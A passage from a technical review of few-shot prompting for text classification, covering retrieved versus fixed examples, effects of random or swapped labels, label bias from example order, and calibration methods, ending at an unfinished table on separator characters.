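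Retrieval probably looks better here than it would on most texts. Server messages repeat constantly with small changes, such as a different time or process number. Masri and colleagues removed exact duplicates but then split the messages at random, so many test messages probably had near-duplicates among the labelled ones. A model could then do well by copying the label of the closest example. The fair baseline is a program that picks the most common label among the five retrieved messages without using a language model. Film reviews rarely have near-duplicates, so retrieval should help less with them.

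In their review of earlier work, Masri and colleagues describe a comparison with random examples that showed a more modest benefit. The OmniLLP system suggested severity levels for logging statements in Java programs, using examples from related parts of the same project. It improved AUC, a measure of how well a model's scores separate the categories, by up to 8% over its baselines, one of which used random examples.

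#### When retrieval made things worse

Qwen3-1.7B and the DeepSeek model were less accurate with retrieval than with no examples. In case the prompt was too long, Masri and colleagues reduced the number of retrieved messages for Qwen3-1.7B from five to three and then to one, but its accuracy fell further, to 26.5% with one message. They conclude that the model is too limited to use the retrieved information. But the smaller Qwen3-0.6B reached 88.1% with retrieval, so size alone can't explain the failure. Qwen3-1.7B may have skipped much of its usual reasoning, since it took 0.9 seconds per message with retrieval and 3.0 seconds with fixed examples.

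Another disadvantage of retrieval for research is that each text gets a different prompt. Two nearly identical reviews can receive different labels because their retrieved examples differ. An error in one labelled text can also affect the labels of every new text that resembles it. With a fixed list of examples, the researcher can print the whole prompt in a paper for readers to check.

### How many examples to use

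The first few examples usually help most, and Bayes' rule helps explain why. In the film-review calculation, the probability that the thin-plot review is positive is 0.58 with no borderline examples, 0.82 with one, 0.92 with two and 0.94 with three. It cannot exceed 0.95, the probability under the correct reading, so more examples of the same kind add almost nothing.

An example that clarifies the boundary between two categories may not help with others, so accuracy should keep improving for longer as examples are added to a task with many categories. Cook and Song used bank queries with 77 categories. Showing each category ten times takes 770 examples, and the researcher pays to send them all with every query. OpenAI's guide recommends putting repeated material at the start of the prompt, where its system can reuse earlier computation at a lower cost. This works for a long fixed list but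 not for retrieved examples, which change from text to text.

More examples can also reduce accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B scored 1.0% on the server messages without examples and 0.0% with five, because it began to write long replies instead of a single digit. Its average time per message rose from 0.08 seconds to 39 seconds. A long list of examples also gives a model more chances to pick up an accidental pattern, such as every negative example being short.

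A researcher can find where the gains stop by testing lists of examples of different lengths. *The Few-Shot Saturation Curve* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, sensibly recommends building each list by adding to the previous one. If the lists of two and four examples have none in common, a difference in their results may come from the choice of examples rather than the number. But the post is wrong to suggest that 50 test texts are enough to detect changes of 1–2%, because each text then accounts for two percentage points of accuracy. If 10% of texts are classified correctly by only one of two prompts, a two-point difference in accuracy becomes significant in McNemar's test only with about 960 texts. The post also advises stopping as soon as the gain falls below 1%, but on a small test set chance would mostly determine when that happens.

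### Do strong models still need examples?

Some writers now claim that examples no longer help strong models. Much of the evidence comes from one paper. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested open chat models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. The examples were problems with worked solutions, usually eight per prompt.

One study found that examples had seemed to help mainly because of a scoring error. The prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box, but common scoring programs took the last number in the reply instead, so they marked many correct zero-shot answers as wrong. When the prompt included examples, models copied a form of answer that the programs could read.

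After correcting the scoring for every prompt, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing examples, including random choice, similarity to the new problem and a preference for longer solutions. For recent models, the results were mostly no better than zero-shot. The few gains on GSM8K from changing the number of examples were around 0.2%. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, so the models' answers seemed to depend on the instruction and very little on the examples. Weaker models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama-2-7B, still benefited from the examples.

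tianpan.co's *Prompting Reasoning Models Differently* (2026) turns this into a general rule for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and describes the Qwen2.5 series as "strong reasoning models". But the Qwen2.5 models in the study were ordinary chat models that the prompt told to reason step by step. Cheng and colleagues used a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, only to write some of the examples.

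The result also doesn't obviously apply to deciding where a category ends. The correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a capable model needs the examples only to show the expected format. But whether a thin plot makes a review negative depends on the researcher's definition. Examples can supply that definition, and they largely did for GPT 5.4 in Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments.

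The direct evidence on classification supports the weaker claim that strong models gain less from examples. GPT-5.2 improved on all five datasets, but its average gain of 1.4 points was about a fifth of Qwen3-8B's 6.7. Strong models start with higher scores, so they have less room to improve. Guo and colleagues tested only four examples, so a longer or better-chosen list might have helped more. They also report no results with examples for their long-reasoning setting.

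Fixed examples had mixed effects on how well small reasoning models classified the server messages. Masri and colleagues count the three Qwen3 models, the DeepSeek model and Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning as reasoning models. Four of the five became more accurate, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy doubled. Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning's accuracy fell to zero because it kept writing explanations when the prompt asked for one digit. The models have at most 4 billion parameters, so these results are only weak evidence of how a frontier reasoning model would respond.

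### What the developers advise

The three largest developers give different advice. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* recommends starting without examples for its reasoning models and adding a few if the output has more complex requirements. The guide names o3 and o4-mini, which are old by late 2026. An OpenAI help page recommends a similar order for the company's models in general, with further training as the last resort. This advice fits the results for GPT-5.2, which already performed well without examples on most of the datasets.

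Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5, recommends three to five examples that resemble the real texts and include unusual cases. It says examples also work when the model reasons before answering. An older Anthropic page suggested the same number but also said that more examples meant better performance, a claim the current guide leaves out. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) says examples aren't always necessary and advises starting with one.

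The results with four examples in TextReasoningBench are consistent with Anthropic's range, but they can't show that the range is best, because TextReasoningBench didn't test two examples or twenty. For classification, the number of categories seems a better starting point than a fixed range. Five examples can't cover all six question types in TREC, let alone 77 kinds of bank query.

Google's advice on examples is inconsistent. Google's *Prompt design strategies* for Gemini recommends always including examples and says that sufficiently clear ones can replace the instructions. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* says that clear instructions should always accompany examples, because the model may otherwise pick up unintended patterns. Another Google Cloud page lists examples as an optional part of a prompt. For classification, keeping the instructions is safer, because a few labelled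 reviews can fit several definitions of "positive", and the researcher can state the intended one in a sentence.

The companies also warn about the quality of examples. OpenAI's reasoning guide says that examples should match the instructions very closely, because discrepancies may produce poor results. Anthropic's 2025 post says that its newer models "pay very close attention to details in examples". The models in Cheng and colleagues' study did almost as well with half the words in the examples removed, but they were different models working on mathematics problems, where damaging an example removes nothing the model needs. In a classification prompt, one careless label on a borderline review can change how the model labels similar texts.

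## When the examples' labels are random, swapped or meaningless

Researchers sometimes mislabel the examples in a prompt on purpose. With correct labels, a model that learns from the examples which reviews count as positive gives the same answers as one that merely recognizes a sentiment task and applies the ordinary meaning of "positive". Altering the labels separates the two. There are three common tests:

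| Labels in the examples | Label for "Warm, funny and beautifully acted" | If the model learns the mapping from texts to labels | If it relies on what the label words already mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by coin toss | Accuracy falls toward guessing | Accuracy barely changes |
| Swapped | "negative", while bad reviews are "positive" | It calls good reviews "negative" | It still calls good reviews "positive" |
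| Symbols | "foo", while bad reviews are "bar" | It does about as well as with real words | It can only guess |

Real models often do some of both, and the swapped test gives a rough idea of the mix. Suppose a model choosing between two labels has accuracy *a* with correct examples, and swapped examples reverse a share *f* of its answers, right and wrong alike. Its accuracy against the true labels is then

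$$a_{\text{swap}}=a(1-f)+(1-a)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{a-a_{\text{swap}}}{2a-1}$$

A model that is 90% accurate drops to 10% if it reverses every answer and to 50% if it reverses half of them. A score of 50% is hard to interpret, because a model that had started guessing would also get it.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) began the debate over whether examples need correct labels with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, and by 2.6 on average in classification. Even when every label was wrong, the models did better than with no examples.

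Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing which labels exist, what the texts are like and what form an answer takes. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of their setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text in the usual way.

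These results are limited evidence about chat models, because none of the six models was a chat model and the prompts were minimal by default. The examples therefore had to convey the label set and the format. A full instruction already conveys both, so randomly labelled examples add less to it.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) objected that the average hid large differences between datasets. It fitted a straight line to accuracy *y* against the percentage *s* of examples with correct labels:

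$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1 s$$

Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each 1% of examples with a wrong label, or about 31 points when every label was wrong. On one hate speech dataset, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, lost about 80 points. Wrong labels reduced accuracy least on tasks where the model was hardly better than guessing even with correct labels, so it had little accuracy to lose.

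Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured label probabilities as well as accuracy. With random labels, LLaMA-2 70B gave the correct label a lower probability on all nine of their datasets. On film reviews, the average log probability fell by 0.51, which typically makes the correct label about 40% less probable. A label can lose that much probability and still be the most probable one, so accuracy can stay the same. The effect also grew with the number of examples and was stronger in larger models, which are two further reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little of it.

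Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have been in any model's training data. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked the models to identify who wrote each one. All but one of the models did better than chance, so examples can teach a model a mapping that it did not learn in training.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) offer a way to reconcile these findings in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They distinguish recognizing a familiar task from learning a new mapping. Randomly labelled examples only let a model recognize the task, while examples labelled with symbols require it to learn the mapping. Over 16 datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as the models got larger and the prompts got longer, while accuracy with symbols rose with both. Small models did worse with symbols than with random labels, but the largest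 models did clearly better with symbols once they had 32 examples. The prompts with symbols also left out all description of the task, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels.

### Swapped labels in larger models

A Google team ran the swapped test on models of very different sizes in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). The prompts contained 16 examples per category. With all the labels swapped, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. By the formula above, it reversed about 84% of its answers. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than about the level of guessing, and that of small models hardly changed.

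The team concluded that only large models can override the ordinary meaning of a label word. Kossen and colleagues dispute that the division is so sharp. In their tests, models with as few as 7 billion parameters partly learned the swapped labels. But even the large models made less confident predictions than with ordinary labels, and adding examples eventually stopped helping.

Instruction tuning seems to have improved the models' learning from examples but strengthened their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more. The Google team compared the base model PaLM, in three sizes, with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM was better at learning the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest size. With swapped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance.

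This may not hold for every kind of instruction tuning. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and it readily followed examples with swapped labels. The team didn't compare it with GPT-3, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how else the two models differed.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to reverse the effect with further training. They took 22 datasets, removed the instructions and replaced the label words with about 30,000 arbitrary symbols, so that a model could solve the tasks only by learning from the examples. They then tested the models on 11 other datasets, with four examples per category. These are the average accuracies of the largest model, Flan-PaLM 540B:

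| Prompt | Before symbol tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and ordinary label words | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| Ordinary label words only | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Instruction and symbols | 70.7% | 80.0% |
| Symbols only | 58.1% | 63.6% |

Guessing would have scored 42.4%. Before the extra training, replacing the label words with symbols lowered the score by 11.5 points when the prompt had an instruction and by 19.3 when it had none, so an instruction partly makes up for meaningless labels. The training lowered the smallest model's score on ordinary prompts by 6.3 points.

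Symbol tuning also made the models follow swapped labels more often, by 26.5 to 34.0 points depending on model size. On average, the tuned models still did no better than guessing, because the instruction-tuned models had been so far below chance before symbol tuning.

### An override rate that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, ran the swapped test on eight classification tasks with eight newer models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, most of them chat models. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 69.5% accuracy without examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labeled examples, and 52.8% with eight examples whose labels were swapped.

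The paper concludes that small models cannot learn swapped labels. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. If *ŷ* is the model's answer, *y*\* the true label and *φ*(*y*\*) the label that the swapped examples imply, the rate is

$$P\bigl(\hat{y}=y^*\ \text{and}\ \hat{y}=\phi(y^*)\bigr)$$

The swap changes every label, so no answer can equal both *y*\* and *φ*(*y*\*). A model would therefore score zero whether it followed the swapped examples perfectly or ignored them. This result follows from the definition, so it provides no evidence about the models.

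A more useful figure is the share of answers that match the swapped labels. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, it was 52.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. With two categories, every readable wrong answer matches the swapped label, so the paper's accuracy figures give the same share for the other models:

| Model | Eight correct examples | One swapped | Two swapped | Four swapped | Eight swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
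| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 8.1% | 21.5% | 16.6% | 33.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 7.5% | 13.4% | 23.6% | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.0% | 7.7% | 21.7% | 35.3% | 47.9% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 8.2% | 12.7% | 13.0% | 19.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, chat | 6.9% | 9.9% | 15.0% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 9.3% | 13.0% | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.4% |

For most of these models, the share of reversed answers was still rising steeply at eight examples, the most the experiment tested. With eight examples, the chat version of Llama reversed about half of its answers, while text-davinci-002 reversed 84% with 32 examples. A share near one half could also mean that the model had stopped following the ordinary meaning of the labels but had not learned the swapped one. The base version of Llama matched the swapped labels more often than the chat version on four of the five two-label tasks, which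 is consistent with the comparison of PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

Models were less likely to adopt changed labels on tasks with more categories. In the AG News examples, each article was labeled with the topic that came after its true topic in the list. The chat version of Llama gave the true topic for 43.9% of items, the topic implied by the examples for 20.8%, and some other topic for the other 35%.

Examples with swapped labels can even improve accuracy. On QQP, a dataset about whether two questions mean the same thing, they raised Llama's accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%, close to the 78.4% it reached with correct examples. The examples apparently gave Llama useful information about the task despite their labels, as Min and colleagues would have predicted.

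### With more examples

*Seeing the Unseen*, the study of illicit promotion, used longer prompts. The task was to separate illicit posts from benign ones, and most of the label tests used the chat version of Mistral 7B, a small model. With fewer than 16 examples, the model did best with the ordinary labels and poorly with swapped labels or symbols. With 32 or more, it learned the swapped labels and symbols well enough to do as well with them as with the ordinary labels, or slightly better.

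The study may have made this easier by retrieving examples similar to the text, since the model could copy the closest example's label. This retrieval method had worked best in the study's earlier tests. The lasting advantage of meaningful names over symbols, mentioned earlier, came from the study's other task, which had 13 categories.

The same study also tested examples without labels. With 32 of them, Mistral flagged 42% of benign posts as illicit, compared with 8% when the examples had labels, and it did worse overall than with no examples. Half of the dataset was illicit promotion, so including many such posts in the prompt may have made the model more likely to flag the next one.

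Other experiments also suggest that learning swapped labels depends more on the number of examples than on a fixed minimum model size. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), two models with just over a billion parameters learned swapped labels, although their design differed from that of most chat models. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed many more examples to adopt swapped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona. With enough examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model from 2024, came close to its usual accuracy on swapped labels.

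The effect of changing the labels also depends on the task. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Giving the model examples in the prompt worked very badly, and training it further on the task worked much better.

### From the examples to the answer

When a language model processes a token, it can use earlier tokens but not later ones. In a typical prompt, the label comes after the example's text, so the label's position is the first place where the model can combine the two. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) found that information from the examples collects at the label words in the early layers, and that the model uses this information in the later layers to form its answer.

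Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, divide the forming of the answer into two steps. The model first works out the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, then converts it into one of the words that the examples use. They tested this by moving numbers from one run of a model into another:

1. In the first run, the examples use the labels "true" and "false", and the model answers "true" for its test text.
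2. In the second run, the examples use "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The test text is different, and the model answers "dog".
3. At one layer, the researchers replace the second run's numbers for the last token with those from the first run.
4. The second run then continues to its answer.

If the numbers represent the answer but not yet the word for it, the second run should produce "cat", which neither run gave by itself. In the base model Gemma 7B, this happened at least 70% of the time for nearly all the label pairs when the numbers were replaced at layers 18 to 20. An earlier replacement usually left the answer at "dog", and a later one gave "true" more often the later it was made. The researchers found the same two steps in base models as large as Llama 3.1 70B, mostly in settings where the model already did the task well.

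This account helps explain why using symbols as labels reduces large models' performance so little, since only the second step has to change. It doesn't explain why swapped labels are harder to learn than symbols. A plausible reason is that the second step then has to convert the answer into a word that normally means the opposite.

*In-Context Fixation* (Ming Liu, 2026) shows how the second step can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Six small base models classified descriptions as dog or cat. When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models classified at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51–86% when the examples used both labels. In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers still contained the answer "dog" for nearly every text, but the last few layers replaced it with "cat".

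In another test, the eight examples carried nonsense labels drawn from a list of five, such as "vex" and "nit". The models put 42–67% of the probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". A nonsense word is a reasonable continuation when every example ends in one, though Liu treats the result as a failure to use meaning. The result does show how strongly a base model treats the examples' labels as the list of permitted answers.

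Chat models were affected too, losing 52–87 points when all the examples shared one label and the prompt lacked the usual chat formatting. With chat formatting, the loss for Llama 3.2 3B shrank to 18 points, but other model families did not all improve in the same way.

### When the instruction and the examples disagree

A chat model's prompt normally contains an instruction as well, and swapped examples contradict it:

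```
Decide whether each film review is positive or negative.

Review: Warm, funny and beautifully acted
Label: negative

Review: Two hours I will never get back
Label: positive

Review: I would happily see it again tomorrow
Label:
```

Krishna Kumar's prompts put an ordinary instruction above the examples with swapped labels, so a model that kept calling good reviews positive was following the instruction. The paper treats this behavior as a limit on learning, but it would help a researcher whose examples contained mistakes.

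The instruction could instead tell the model that the labels are swapped. Kossen and colleagues found that this helped when the prompt had few examples but made no difference when it had many. They did not test models trained on human judgments as InstructGPT was, so a current chat model might be influenced more by this instruction.

Researchers are more likely to create such a conflict by accident, for example by revising a codebook but keeping the old labelled examples. Mishra and colleagues tested something close to this on their three political datasets. As in their earlier test, they gave each category another category's definition. They then added examples similar to each text and changed only the labels on those examples.

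The models followed the new definitions much more often when the examples' labels matched those definitions than when the examples kept their original labels. Relabelling the examples also changed the models' answers with the original codebook. The codebook weakened the labels' influence but didn't remove it.

The examples could even make the codebook redundant. Llama 3.3 70B had these weighted F1 scores with the original labels and definitions:

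| Dataset | Codebook only | Retrieved examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms | 0.485 | 0.610 | 0.570 |
| US protests | 0.652 | 0.685 | 0.639 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 0.704 | 0.805 | 0.806 |

Mishra and colleagues also ran a baseline that takes the most common label among the retrieved examples, which the study of server messages did not do. On party platforms and political violence, where retrieval helped most, this baseline alone achieved 74–93% of the improvement. Much of the benefit of retrieval therefore came from the retrieved examples' labels. If those labels follow an old codebook, the new annotations can end up following its rules too.

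There is less evidence about the strongest chat models. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023), GPT-3.5 became significantly less accurate when the examples' labels were swapped, but it was classifying rows of personal data, such as credit records, rather than ordinary texts. According to *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), Camassa and Shiller (2026) found that models can stop following an instruction after repeated examples that contradict it, and follow the examples' pattern instead. Scores on standard ability tests were poor predictors of which models would switch, so a more capable model isn't necessarily less likely to do so.

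The closest result for frontier models in classification comes from Wang and colleagues, who reversed a five-point sentiment scale. They reversed it in both the instruction and the examples, so the experiment doesn't show which one a frontier model would follow if the two conflicted. A researcher who has revised a codebook can test this by choosing texts that the old and new rules label differently, and running the prompt on them with and without the old examples.

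## The order and balance of examples, and leanings towards certain labels

Even correctly labelled examples can push a model toward one answer. If three of the four example reviews in a prompt are positive, or the last two are negative, the model may favor that label whatever the next review contains. Researchers call this label bias, and it can also come from the label words themselves.

### Three leanings in GPT-3

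*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) described three kinds of label bias in GPT-3. The model favored whichever label was most frequent among the examples. It also favored labels near the end of the prompt, sometimes even when another label was more frequent. After three positive examples followed by one negative, a version with 2.7 billion parameters called nearly 90% of film reviews negative, although the test set was balanced. Finally, GPT-3 favored common words. On a dataset with 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

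On the 14 topics, adding a single example lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated that example's label. The order of the examples also affected accuracy. With one negative and one positive film review in the prompt, accuracy was 88.5% when the positive review came last and 51.3% when the negative one did.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. On film reviews, some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every text the same label.

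How well an order of examples worked for one model didn't predict how well it worked for another. Between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, the rank correlation of the 24 orders' performance was 0.05. Label patterns, such as two positives followed by two negatives, didn't transfer either. The leaning toward recent labels can't be the whole explanation, because if every model favored the last label, the same patterns would fail in all of them.

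The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy already varied little on easy tasks. Its standard deviation was 0.6 points on film reviews, compared with 7.3 points on separating subjective sentences from objective ones. All these models were base models, and the prompts contained no instruction.

### Example order in newer models

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of reordering examples and replacing them. They drew ten sets of examples for each dataset, put each set in ten orders, and ran the prompts on 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points when the examples were reordered and 2.3 points when they were replaced. With a standard deviation of 2.0, the best and worst of ten random orders typically differ by about six points.

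That is far less than the swings in the small GPT-3, but newer models are not always steadier than the largest GPT-3. On AG News, the standard deviation from reordering was 2.7 points, while Lu and colleagues report 1.7 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, using fewer examples and fewer runs. For GPT-5-nano, it was 2.3 points across all the datasets. The measure does not account for differences between identical runs, so some of this variation may be noise.

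Li and colleagues found a good order of examples by testing many orders on labelled texts. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than a random order on another set.

In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) found much larger failures, even with equal numbers of positive and negative examples in alternating order. They tested the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, and three diffusion models, which fill in a masked reply over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. With eight examples, Llama 3 labelled 91% of film reviews positive and was right about half the time. When the labels for the same reviews were "strong" and "weak", all five models did well.

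The leanings did not always match GPT-3's. An alternating list with an odd number of examples ends on a positive one and contains one more positive than negative. Several models then chose the positive label less often, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues would predict. With the labels "ancient" and "modern", Llama 3 answered "ancient" for 98% of texts when the examples alternated, but mostly "modern" when all the "ancient" examples came first.

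The prompts had no instruction and no list of labels, which probably explains much of this. When Krishna Kumar gave the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B an instruction and eight correct examples, it mislabeled only 7.5% of film reviews. The experiment with bare prompts is good evidence that such prompts can still fail badly on a recent small model, but weak evidence about the prompts researchers would use for annotation.

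Other comparisons suggest that examples usually make answers more consistent. Pecher and colleagues found that adding examples reduced the variation between prompts more than anything else they tried, especially in chat models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that prompt sensitivity fell substantially with the first example, and that chat models were less sensitive than their base versions.

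### Balanced examples for rare categories

When categories differ in size, a researcher has to decide whether the examples should reflect that. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning* (ICCS 2025), Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues compared randomly chosen examples with the same number of examples divided equally among the categories. They used four datasets and three chat models, and repeated each experiment with ten different draws.

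The benefit was clearest for "optimism", the rarest of four emotions in a set of tweets, which made up 8.7% of the test texts. These are the F1 scores for that category:

| Model | Random examples | Balanced, random order | Balanced, grouped, rarest category last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.568 | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.439 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.619 | 0.628 | 0.637 |

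Balancing the examples raised scores by five to six points for the two weaker models and by about one point for the largest, perhaps partly because the random prompts often had no example of optimism. If 8.7% of the available tweets are optimistic, a random draw of four contains none 69% of the time, and a draw of twelve contains none 34% of the time. A random draw that included at least one example of each category might do nearly as well as a balanced one.

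The order of the balanced examples mattered less. Szczęsny and colleagues recommend cycling through the categories from the most common to the rarest. Averaged over the datasets, this order scored 1.5 points higher than a random one for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.5 for Mixtral and 0.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Mixtral, grouping the examples by category scored slightly higher than cycling.

The advantage probably doesn't come from some categories being more common than others, because three of the four datasets were almost or exactly balanced. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's gain came from one of these, a sarcasm dataset in which 53.5% of texts were not sarcastic. The recommended order there means that each pair of examples ends with a sarcastic one. The tweets were the only clearly unbalanced dataset, and no two orders differed by more than 1.2 points in overall score on them.

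### Correcting the leaning

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labelled texts beyond the examples in the prompt. The researcher runs the prompt with an empty text, or a placeholder such as "N/A", where the review would go. A model without label bias should then find every label equally likely. Any difference is an estimate of the bias, and the researcher divides it out:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)\,/\,P(y\mid\text{empty})}{\sum_k P(k\mid x)\,/\,P(k\mid\text{empty})}$$

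This is called contextual calibration. (In statistics, calibration more often means checking whether a model that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time.) Suppose that the empty text gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 and a real review gives it 0.6:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Real review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Review divided by empty text | 0.86 | 1.33 |
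| Rescaled to add up to one | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The label changes from positive to negative. The model leaned toward "positive" for this review, but less than it does when it is given no review, so the review itself counts as evidence for "negative".

With two labels, the correction is the same as raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7. For one of their film-review prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy, so GPT-3's probabilities mostly separated positive reviews from negative ones, but the 0.5 threshold was too low.

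Calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on AG News from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt had no examples. On film reviews with four examples, where the model already did well, accuracy rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%.

Calibration moves the threshold for labelling a review positive, but it doesn't change which of two reviews the model rates as more positive. If a bad order of examples also makes the model worse at telling reviews apart, calibration won't fix that. This may be why Lu and colleagues found that calibration made prompts much more accurate on average, but accuracy still varied widely with the order of examples.

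#### Better estimates of the bias

No placeholder is perfectly neutral. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the placeholder and 79.4% with "the man." They averaged the probabilities from three placeholders to reduce the problem.

In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J strings of random words taken from the tweets it was to classify, about half of which were hateful. It assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. Random English words produced no such leaning, so the vocabulary of the tweets was enough to cause it, and a placeholder like "N/A" can't detect it.

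Their method averages the probabilities over 20 random strings, each as long as a typical text, and divides by that average. They also tried it on the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 with an instruction in the prompt. The model's average macro-F1 on three tweet datasets was 64.1% without calibration. The placeholder method lowered it to 56.7%, while using random words from the dataset raised it to 68.1%.

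Tasks that compare two sentences cause another problem. If a researcher writes "N/A" in place of both the question and the answer, the two match, and the model may take this as a sign that one fits the other. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found that this skewed the correction, and that random words could fail on such tasks too. They proposed averaging the label probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled texts:

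$$\bar P(y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}P(y\mid x_i)$$

The researcher divides by the average of the probabilities from the texts being classified, instead of the probabilities for an empty text. The method needs no extra runs of the model, because it reuses probabilities the model has already produced.

Guo and Yuan compared the three methods on 45 cases in which a model with eight examples gave nearly every text the same label. The placeholder and the random words each fixed 16 cases. Batch calibration restored an even mix of labels in all 45 and good accuracy in 36. In the other nine, the probabilities contained no usable information about the texts, so no threshold would have helped.

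#### When the correction does harm

Guo and Yuan's test sets were balanced, which suits batch calibration because the method treats any difference between the categories' average probabilities as bias. In many datasets, though, one category really is more common.

Take a moderation task in which 3% of posts are unsafe. Suppose a model gives the unsafe posts an average probability of 0.90 of being unsafe, and the safe posts 0.05. The average over all posts is

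$$0.03\times0.90+0.97\times0.05\approx0.076$$

Dividing by the averages lowers the threshold for "unsafe" from 0.5 to 0.076. A harmless post with an "unsafe" probability of 0.10, which the model had classified correctly, now gets a corrected probability of 0.58 and is wrongly flagged. With 97 safe posts for every three unsafe ones, wrong flags would outnumber correct ones even if only a modest share of safe posts were affected.

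A researcher who knows roughly how common each category is can divide by the averages and then multiply by those shares. With shares of 3% and 97%, the same post ends up at about 0.04. But estimating the shares requires a random sample of labelled texts, which could also be used to set the threshold directly.

The method Lu and colleagues used to choose an order has the same weakness. One of their two measures favors the order that spreads the labels most evenly over a set of texts, but an even spread suggests a good order only if the categories are about equally common.

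#### Where the probabilities are missing

All these corrections need a probability for every label, which many hosted chat models don't provide. Calibration is also less suited to a model that reasons before it answers. The reasoning has usually determined the label before the model writes it, so the label's probability may be close to 0 or 1 regardless of any bias in the reasoning.

A researcher without access to probabilities can still check for label bias by comparing how often each label appears in the output with how often it appears in a labelled sample. Testing with an empty text is less informative for a chat model, which may output a request for the missing review instead of a label.

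### The character between examples

A list of examples also needs something to separate one from the next, usually a line break. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including commas, hash signs and question marks, while keeping the examples and questions the same. They put everything in one user message and ran four open chat models on three multiple-choice tests. The gaps between the best and worst separator, in percentage points, were:

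| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (science) | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
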